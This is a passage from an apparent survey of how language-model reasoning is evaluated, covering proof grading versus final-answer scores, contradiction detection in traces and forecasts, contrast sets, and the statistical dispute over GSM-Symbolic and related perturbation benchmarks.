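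At least one of these shortcuts is sound. A model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root of the number to estimate the size of the primes, tests nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as an invalid shortcut because the model avoided the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves that the answer is right.

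Ren and colleagues also call their rates lower bounds, because the judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had identified in a test set of 300 solutions. However, the judge flagged 32.4% of those solutions and the experts 35.2%, so about a third of the judge's flags were false alarms. These nearly offset the missed shortcuts, so the true rates could be lower than the reported ones.

### Turning a proof into a short answer

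Changing the format of inequality problems can create a shortcut. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) turned proof exercises into questions with short answers. For example, an exercise to prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b might become a question asking for the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. A model can try a = b = 1, see that C can't be more than 2, and answer 2. The answer is correct, but a single test case doesn't show that the inequality holds for all other positive a and b. Other questions ask which of several relations holds between two expressions, and always giving the most common answer gets 26% of those right.

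The IneqMath benchmark has 200 new olympiad-level problems written by IMO-level medalists. A solution passes only if its final answer is right and four automatic judges find no fault in it. The judges check for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, rounded numbers in place of exact ones, and arithmetic errors. The last column of the table is the second divided by the first.

| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer, no fault found (%) | Share of right answers with no fault found (%) |
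|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 24 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 13 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 57 |

Grok 3 mini has the highest final-answer score of these models and o3 the lowest, but o3 has the most solutions that pass every check. o3's final-answer score may be too low because all four models had a limit of 10,000 tokens. With a higher limit, o3 passed every check on about 31% of the problems, while o1 stayed at 8.0%.

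People did not grade these solutions, so the results depend on the judges. On solutions that people had labeled, the four judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.80 for arithmetic to 0.96 for missing steps and rounding. This agreement is good, and much better than a single general judge achieved. Still, a false alarm from any one of the four judges is enough to fail a sound solution.

### Missing steps and false steps

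Most of the faults in IneqMath were omissions. Averaged over the models, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap, while 6.8% had an arithmetic error. For example, a model that writes only "16/64 = 1/4" omits its working, whereas one that gets there by crossing out the sixes uses a false rule. Guo and colleagues would fail both solutions, and Wang and colleagues would too if the omitted step was essential.

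In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They counted only false claims as errors, so omitting a proof, making a plausible claim without support, or trying an approach and dropping it was not an error in itself. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error, a false-positive rate of 15.6%.

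That rate is far below the rates for olympiad problems in 2025, but the models, the subject and the grading rule all differ. The labels are also uncertain. Physicists read 174 of the solutions, two language models debated every solution, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time, and the lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24 false positives.

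A missing step is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a false one, because the model may have worked the step out and not written it down. Reasoning models usually produce a long trace and then a shorter solution, and graders often see only the solution. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave models 382 competition problems and accepted a solution only if its final answer was right and its justification complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4% of the problems with an ordinary prompt, but its score fell by 31.7 points when the prompt strongly urged brevity. Petrov and colleagues explain that shortening led models to skip important steps or state them without proof. The brevity prompt presumably didn't make the model worse at mathematics, so many of the extra failures must come from how it wrote up its solutions.

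Some gaps in a proof are there because the model couldn't fill them. In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory proofs, human graders saw models start the right argument and often reach the key intermediate step, but fail to finish the case analysis or induction. The missing work may have been the hard part of the proof. An unstated assumption can also make a proof false in general, so the experts in *QEDBENCH* marked proofs down for it. A grader who sees only the written solution can't always tell whether the model could have filled the gap, so it would help if studies reported missing steps and false steps separately.

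### Newer models

Proof scores show the improvement most clearly. The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) scored just under 5% on it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the follow-up to MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 contest. The table also gives each model's score on contests with final answers and on BrokenArXiv, which tests whether a model avoids claiming to prove a false statement.

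| Model | Final-answer contests (%) | USAMO 2026 proofs (%) | BrokenArXiv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |

A jury of language models graded the USAMO solutions, and humans then reviewed every solution. The review changed the total scores by less than a point for the three models with published before-and-after figures. Individual judges were less reliable. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, compared with 47.0% after human review. A reviewer who starts from the jury's grades might tend to accept them, but other evidence of improvement doesn't have this weakness. The official jury of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, graded proofs from a DeepSeek system at 86%, which would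 have put it among the top three human participants. In *GTBench*, human experts accepted 81% of GPT-5's proofs on one group of problems, but fewer than a third of the proofs from any other model.

The improvement is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points worse on proofs. The two sets of scores come from different contests, and six USAMO problems are too few for close comparisons between models. But a gap this large suggests that models with similar final-answer scores can still differ in their ability to justify their answers.

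The results from Petrov and colleagues put an upper limit on the false-positive rate, which scores on proofs cannot do because a proof has no separate final answer to get right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a correct answer with a complete justification on 93.4% of the problems. If all its other answers were also correct, its false-positive rate would be 6.6%, the highest possible. The same calculation gives a maximum of 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 39.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These limits assume that the automatic check was accurate. On a sample of 200 solutions from the tested models, it wrongly accepted 10 and wrongly rejected 3, so the true limits could be somewhat higher. Most of the 10 left out an important step in an approach that could plausibly have worked.

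Final answers were still a poor guide to the proofs across that whole sample. Judging solutions by their final answers alone gave the same result as GPT-5.4's assessment of the full proof for 73% of them. A wrong answer can't have a correct proof, so nearly all of the other 27% must be right answers with proofs that GPT-5.4 rejected.

The human-graded evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the gap has narrowed for the best models on competition mathematics, and it is stronger than the evidence from CoT-Pass@k, whose judges missed planted errors. However, none of these studies had people grade the older and the newest models on the same problems by the same rule, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even so, the change on the USAMO is too large for a difference in grading to explain.

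The gap persists on harder material. The 15.6% that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics comes from models of the same generation as those in the table, under a rule that ignores missing steps. This fits the formula above, since a model that rarely fails on olympiad problems may still fail often on harder ones, and some of its unsound attempts will give the right answer. BrokenArXiv tests models on results from recent mathematics papers that have been altered to be false, so any proof of one must contain a fault. GPT-5.5 failed on 28% of these statements, and Claude Opus 4.6 on more than 95%.

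## Detecting contradictions

A contradiction can reveal an error without an answer key, because if two statements can't both be true, at least one is false. Even a tester who doesn't understand a proof well enough to grade it can find errors this way. The conflict can be between two steps of a trace, between the reasoning and the answer, or between the answers to different questions. The problem itself can also contain a contradiction, which the model should point out.

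| Where the conflict is | Example | How testers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Between two steps | Says that the greatest common divisor of 36 and 84 is 12, then that it is 6 | Compare pairs of steps, or ask a judge |
| Between the reasoning and the answer | Divides 36 and 84 by 12 to get 3 and 7, then answers 3/8 | Hide the answer and ask a judge which answer the reasoning supports |
| Between answers to related questions | Says that 36/84 is more than 2/5 but that 48/112 is less | Ask both questions and apply a rule |
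| Within the problem | Asks for a fraction that equals 3/7 and is more than 1/2 | Plant a conflict and see whether the model reports it |

### Between two steps

One way to find contradictions in a trace is to run an inference model, the type of classifier that ROSCOE uses, on every pair of steps. A trace of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 steps and 4,950 for 100. The computation may be manageable, but false alarms are a bigger problem. A classifier that wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs would report about 50 in a flawless trace of 100 steps.

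Comparing statements in pairs also misses some contradictions. "Ana is older than Ben," "Ben is older than Cam" and "Cam is older than Ana" can't all be true, but any two of them can. Checking every set of three statements would catch this, but 100 steps contain 161,700 such sets, and it would still miss contradictions that only appear among four or more statements.

A judge can instead read the whole trace at once. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this approach on explanations that language models gave when asked who a pronoun refers to in a short sentence. In one sentence, a cleaner got mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". A model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner. GPT-4 detected self-contradictory reasoning in these explanations with an F1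 score of 52.2% on one test set. Four computer science students averaged 66.7% on a sample from the same set.

These scores are weak evidence of how well models detect contradictions between steps, though, because Liu and colleagues also counted correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and wrong reasoning with a right answer, as self-contradictory. Of the 129 self-contradictory explanations in that test set, only about one had steps that contradicted each other. The set with the most such cases had about 34, and GPT-4's F1 score for finding them was 28%.

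Newer models do much better on planted contradictions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, altered explanations of moral judgments about pictured scenes. When an explanation contained a contradiction, 69% of people said it had an error, compared with 15.5% when it was clean. Six models detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Both people and models were worse at noticing missing steps, probably because a contradiction gives the reader something specific to find. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unaltered explanations, so a search for contradictions would overlook much of what is wrong with real explanations.

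A detector also has to allow for self-correction, because a model that corrects a mistake contradicts its earlier statement but resolves the conflict. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) therefore had a judge look for unresolved contradictions in models' reasoning on tasks that require finding the best explanation for some evidence. Traces that ended in a wrong answer had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. These contradictions might serve as an early warning of a wrong answer, but harder questions could cause both. Salimi and colleagues reviewed samples of the judge's output but did not systematically measure its accuracy.

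### Between the reasoning and the answer

Judges may approve a solution just because its answer is right, so it helps to hide the answer. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, tested six Llama and Qwen models this way on multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and politics, in six languages. They translated the traces into English and removed the final answers. A judge then chose the option that the remaining reasoning supported, or called it inconclusive. If the judge's choice differed from the model's answer, the trace counted as a mismatch. The table shows percentages averaged over the six models.

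| Language | Accuracy | Mismatches among all answers | Among right answers | Among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Spanish | 84.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| Ukrainian | 82.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 13.9 |
| Arabic | 79.7 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| Korean | 79.6 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Hindi | 78.2 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 21.4 |

Mismatches generally became more common as accuracy fell, although Korean had far more than Hindi at a similar accuracy. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that models often reach right answers for the wrong reasons in languages with less training text. The table supports this only for Korean. In the other five languages, the mismatch rate among right answers stays between 1.3% and 1.9%. Nearly all the increase in mismatches in those languages comes from wrong answers, which are more frequent and more likely to conflict with the reasoning.

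Translation errors might account for some of the Korean mismatches, since the only reported check by a native speaker covered 30 Spanish examples. The judge adds further uncertainty because it chose the same answer as the human annotators in only 15 of 24 cases (62.5%), which is a weak basis for measuring rates of a few percent.

Evaluators can also compare a model's reasoning with its answer when the question has no right answer, as in many safety tests. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 sort 60 labeled transcripts into consistent ones and six types of inconsistency, such as "reversal", where the reasoning favors one decision and the model makes another. Claude's overall F1 score was 0.82, but it mislabeled all five transcripts whose reasoning contradicted itself. It probably labeled most of them as another type of inconsistency, because it seems to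 have labeled only about one inconsistent transcript as consistent.

Santano found inconsistency rates from 0% to 26% in ordinary transcripts from three models, depending on the model and the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, on multiple-choice questions about stages of a model's training. But Google supplies only a summary of that model's trace, so the full trace may have supported some of the answers counted as inconsistent. A consistent transcript does not establish faithfulness either.

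### Between answers to related questions

Rules that connect different questions are most useful when nobody can grade the answers directly, for example because the model is better at the task than any person or because the outcome is years away. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than people do. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. The program rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of 200,000 positions. When the ratings differ, even a beginner can tell that at least one of them is wrong, though not which one.

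For forecasts, one simple rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a 0.70 probability that it will rain tomorrow and, in a separate session, a 0.45 probability that it won't. The size of the violation is

|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| = |0.70 + 0.45 − 1| = 0.15

A bettor could profit from this inconsistency. Suppose the model will buy any bet at the price its probabilities imply. The bettor sells it one ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for $0.70, and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for $0.45. The bettor collects $1.15 and pays out $1, since exactly one ticket wins, keeping $0.15 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, one exists if and only if the probabilities are inconsistent.

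The difference of 0.15 treats all violations of the same size alike, even though an error of 0.10 matters more when an event is very unlikely. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead use the guaranteed profit in a market whose prices move as people trade. For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, using natural logarithms, it is

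−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The rain forecasts score 0.024, above the cutoff of 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues use to count a violation. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 score 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.10.

Another of the ten rules Paleka and colleagues used is that an event can't be more likely than something it implies. For example, a team's chance of winning a tournament can't exceed its chance of reaching the final. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the negation rule in 58% of tests and the implication rule in 27%.

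Testing one rule at a time can miss conflicts that involve many answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a stock's return falling within a certain range. They computed the set of bets against all 14 answers with the largest guaranteed profit. They report this profit per dollar of bets, measuring each bet by its payout, so the two rain tickets would give 7.5 cents. The models' averages ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Consistency also depended on the prompt, and irrelevant details in it could make the violations ten times as large.

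A model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which breaks no rule of probability. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything will always pass the negation rule. In arithmetic, a model that crosses out shared digits reduces 13/34 to 1/4 and 26/68 to 2/8, which is also 1/4. The two fractions are equal, so the answers are consistent, but both are wrong. Asking for 13/34 as a decimal might expose the mistake, since it is about 0.38, not 0.25. Adding related questions can reveal more contradictions, but consistency doesn't prove that the answers are right, however many questions are asked.

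More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models rank in a similar order by consistency and by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But the relationship depends on which consistency rule is tested. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and consistency with a rule about conditional probabilities on one set of questions. On another set, the correlation for the negation rule was −0.36, so forecasters that broke this rule more tended to be somewhat more accurate.

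Consistency and accuracy are probably correlated in part because better models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey certain rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. Training for accuracy to improve consistency may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that a model broke fewer rules after it was trained on the outcomes of its forecasts. These results suggest that consistency is more a by-product of good forecasting than a way to achieve it.

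### Within the problem

A problem can also contain contradictory premises, and a model that answers it anyway has missed the contradiction. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 openly available models on chains of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", along with the fact that A holds. Another premise stated that an item in the middle of the chain was false. The models had to say whether the last item was true, false or indeterminate, and only "indeterminate" counted as correct. No two premises directly contradict each other, so comparing them in pairs would not have revealed the conflict.

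Five small instruction-tuned models, which gave short direct answers, all scored 0%, although they had followed chains of 128 rules perfectly when there was no contradiction. Two larger instruction-tuned models scored 0% and 0.3%. Nine models that write a reasoning trace before answering scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

The models that scored zero kept following the chain, but they may have been able to detect the conflict. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt never told the models to answer "indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply everything, so "true" is a defensible answer. Only the final label counted, so a model that pointed out the conflict but answered "true" would have received no credit. The instruction-tuned models also had a limit of 128 tokens, while most of the reasoning models had 8,192.

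Other results suggest that the prompt isn't the whole explanation, because some models often fail to report contradictions even when explicitly allowed to. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of objects and let them answer that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o did so in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%.

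*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) uses three versions of each problem: the original, one with a planted flaw, and the flawed version with an explicit instruction about errors. Comparing them helps separate the ability to find a flaw from the habit of looking for one. A model that reports the flaw only when it gets the instruction can find it but doesn't do so by default.

The tester must also check that a planted contradiction is real. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) starts from math problems that a strong model can solve and has a model rewrite them to include a planned contradiction. A model that knows the plan then checks that the new problem has no solution, and people check the final test set. As with judges, the tester also needs to measure the false-alarm rate on the original problems.

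## Testing with altered versions of a problem

These tests compare a model's answers to a problem and to edited versions of it. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same trick gives a wrong answer if the fraction is changed to 16/65. Unlike the problems with planted contradictions, every version has a correct answer, so a program can grade the responses. The results can be hard to interpret, though, because an edit may also make the problem harder or less clear.

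### Contrast sets

A *contrast set* is a test item and small edits of it, most of which change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* because test data often have gaps that let a simple rule score well. In one collection of sentence pairs, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the first sentence implies the second. A model can learn to rule out implication whenever it sees "cat" and still score well on test questions from the same collection.

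Formally, a contrast set around an item x is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where x′ is an edited item, y′ is its correct answer, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two items, which must be less than some small ε. In practice, experts decide what counts as a small edit. One item pairs a photograph with the true statement that two similarly colored chow dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes the statement false. Here is a contrast set for the crossing-out rule:

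| Fraction | Lowest terms | Result of crossing out the sixes |
|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 16/65 | 16/65 | 1/5 |
| 16/68 | 4/17 | 1/8 |
| 26/64 | 13/32 | 1/2 |

*Contrast consistency* is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. Crossing out has an accuracy of 25% on this set and a consistency of 0. Even a model with an 80% chance of getting each item right gets all four right only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, if its errors are independent. With ten items per set, the figure is 11%, so consistency scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

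Consistency also depends on how the errors cluster. A model with an average accuracy of 80% on sets of four can have a consistency anywhere from 20%, if each error falls in a different set, to 80%, if the model fails every item in a fifth of the sets. It is therefore best to report average accuracy as well.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets of edited test items for ten datasets and found that models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. In many cases, one person could make 1,000 edited items in about a week. The experts didn't select edits that a particular model would fail, which would have biased the test against that model. A contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one, because a model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

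### What an edit changes

Edits to a problem differ in whether the original solution method still works. Suppose a question reads, "36 of the 84 pupils in a class are girls. What fraction is that, in lowest terms?"

| Edit | Example | Answer | Does the old method work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 of 84 pupils are girls | 3/7 | Yes |
| New names | 36 of 84 club members are women | 3/7 | Yes |
| New numbers | 48 of 84 pupils are girls | 4/7 | Yes |
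| Irrelevant fact | 36 of 84 pupils are girls, and five of the girls are tall | 3/7 | Yes |
| New method needed | How many more girls must join to make the fraction exactly 1/2? | 12 | No |

If a model solves the original problem but fails when the names change, it probably didn't have a reliable method. Failure when the numbers change is less clear evidence of this, because the new arithmetic may be harder. An edit that makes the familiar method no longer apply tests whether the model can detect this, but the model must also be able to use another method.

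### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test that changes a problem but keeps the method for solving it is GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 GSM8K questions and turned each into a template, with variables in place of its names and numbers. Each variable has a range of values, and conditions keep the answer sensible, for example by making sure that a number of people is whole. They generated 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models.

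On the original questions, 21 of the models scored above the middle of their range on the new versions. Scores varied less when only the names changed than when the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The first extra clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the second gives a discount on bills over $10. Another set of questions, GSM-NoOp, adds a fact that sounds relevant but isn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

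| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that these models don't reason logically but imitate solution steps from their training data. The errors caused by irrelevant facts are better evidence for this than the drop in accuracy from added clauses, which is weak evidence because the clauses make the problems harder. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most of the stronger models did no better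 after being shown eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant fact, although some weaker models improved a lot.

Some of these questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader who assumes that every fact in a question is relevant might subtract the donated items, as o1-preview and o1-mini did. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report how people do on these questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from ambiguity.

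### The dispute over the statistics

Researchers have disagreed about whether the smaller drops from new names and numbers are real. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the 50 scores on the new versions with the score on the originals and treats the original score as exact. Most of the drops were significant by this test. But the original score comes from only 100 questions, so at an accuracy of 60% it has a standard error of about 5 points, which is as large as many of the drops. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025 that a test should allow for uncertainty in both scores, and found that several of the results were then not significant.

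Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and ran 20 of the models again. They analyzed the answers of each one with a *mixed model*, which they write as

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

"Correct" is whether an answer is right, and "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The analysis estimates how much using a new version changes the odds of a right answer. The term (1|Id) gives each of the 100 templates its own baseline difficulty, since some questions are hard in every version. Without this term, the analysis would treat 50 versions of one question as 50 unrelated questions, and the results would look more certain than they are.

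For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the odds of solving a new version of a question were 0.23 times the odds of solving the original. If Phi-2 has a 60% chance of solving an original question, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 0.23 gives 0.345 to 1, or a 26% chance of solving a new version. To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of the templates, with repeats allowed, and fitted the mixed model to each.

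Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly, all for the worse. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant. The other drops may still be real, since 19 of the 20 models did worse on the new versions and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. But this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easier than the new versions, all the models would appear to drop.

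The originals do seem easier in one respect, because their numbers are smaller. The share of numbers below a given size differed by as much as 12 percentage points between the two sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that, judging by the number of digits in the answers, the range of numbers did not increase significantly. To allow for the size of the numbers, Długosz and colleagues summed the logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question and included the total in the mixed model. The difference between originals and new versions then remained significant for only four of the eight models.

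Larger numbers don't fully explain the other four drops, though. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, much closer to 1, where 1 means no change. For Gemma-2b, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the drop lost its statistical significance mostly because the estimate became less certain.

Number size may matter even for a model that rarely makes arithmetic mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the equations Gemma-2-9b-it wrote were correct on GSM8K, compared with 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every equation right in a four-equation problem falls from about 96% to 93%.

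The drop also depended on the prompt. When Długosz and colleagues had the models write a short Python program, which a computer then ran, Phi-2's drop was no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of four alternative prompts. Phi-2 therefore seems to struggle mostly with arithmetic, and other models may depend on a familiar format. The researchers infer several other causes, such as difficulty tracking which number belongs to which object, but acknowledge that answers alone can't confirm them.

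Mirzadeh and colleagues have replied to Ivanova and colleagues, though not to the later re-analysis. They concede that the drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but reject the assumptions. In their view, it is a mistake to treat each answer as a coin toss with the same chance of success. A student who knows all of grade-school mathematics and no high-school mathematics will always score 10 out of 20 on a test with ten questions of each kind. Similarly, a model that truly understands a question should solve it whatever names it contains, so

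P(new version right | original right) = 1

P(new version right | original wrong) = 0

Gemma-2-9b didn't behave this way even when only the names changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make slips too, but consider them very rare on such simple questions.

The reply gives good evidence that the models are inconsistent across versions of a question, but not that they do worse on new versions than on the originals. In the re-analysis, Gemma-2-27b-it got 87.6% of the new versions right, but its answers were all right or all wrong for only 56 of the 100 templates. This standard is demanding because each question has 51 versions, and a model with a 99% chance on every version would get all 51 right only 60% of the time. Still, Gemma was far from the all-or-nothing behavior that Mirzadeh and colleagues expect of a true reasoner. The mixed model also addresses part of their objection,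 because it doesn't assume that all questions are equally difficult.

The largest drop in the original study may be a mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that Gemma-7b's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 25.6% on the new versions, but they list the same average and spread on those versions for its instruction-tuned counterpart. Four other pairs of models also have identical figures. Długosz and colleagues found almost no change for Gemma-7b, from 48.0% to 47.7%.

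These models probably do score slightly worse on average on the altered problems, partly because the numbers are larger, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that they can't reason. It is also weak evidence about current models. The re-analysis covers only openly available models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent, and GPT-4o's score hardly changed even in the original study.

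### Edits that defeat the method

A model that has learned a general method for a type of question will pass tests like GSM-Symbolic, even if it can't tell when the method applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still works on the *simple perturbation* but fails on the *hard perturbation*, whose wording stays close to the original. Both edits change the answer, so a model that recites the original answer will be wrong.

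In one problem, ten people sit around a table, three are chosen at random, and the model must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbors, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. There are 720 ordered choices, and 20 meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

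| Model | Original (%) | Simple (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. But the annotators were told to make problems that need harder skills, so we would expect a drop even from a model that had never seen the originals. The models' errors are better evidence of memorization. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorized methods or assumptions, though these samples are small.

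Even these errors can have another explanation. One original problem asks for all whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and its hard version asks for the smallest. o1-mini found the right numbers, 10 and 13, but gave both. Huang and colleagues count this as memorizing what the original asked for, but a model that had never seen the original might also overlook the word "smallest". o1-mini was right in 75% of 20 attempts at this problem, so it could follow the instruction.

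Showing models the original problem and its solution helped nearly all of them on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it gave models some useful mathematics but also led them to copy a method that no longer worked, and most gained less than 5% overall. This is fairly direct evidence that a familiar solution can mislead a model, since the tester knows that the model has just seen it.

### Memorized logic puzzles

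Researchers usually cannot know which problems were in a model's training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* by doing the training themselves, on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. For example, Ana says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both of the same kind. Ana must be a knight and Ben a knave. If Ben instead says that they are of different kinds, Ana must be a knave and Ben a knight. A program can make such edits and find the new answers automatically.

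Xie and colleagues measure memorization by how many puzzles a model solves but then fails after an edit:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the edit. The score is the model's accuracy multiplied by one minus this ratio. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the edit, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. A model that solves nothing scores 0, so a low score is good only if accuracy is high.

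The score can also be high without any memorization. A model with an independent 70% chance of solving each puzzle scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The tester therefore needs to compare scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones. Xie and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini and found that both generally had higher memorization scores on the training puzzles. On training puzzles with eight people, the score was about 0.5.

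However, the models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. GPT-4o-mini originally solved almost no eight-person puzzles. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52% of new ones. As Llama-3-8B's training continued, it memorized more puzzles, but among the training puzzles it solved, it failed the edited versions of a smaller share. Finding that a model has memorized some test questions therefore doesn't show that it can't reason about others.

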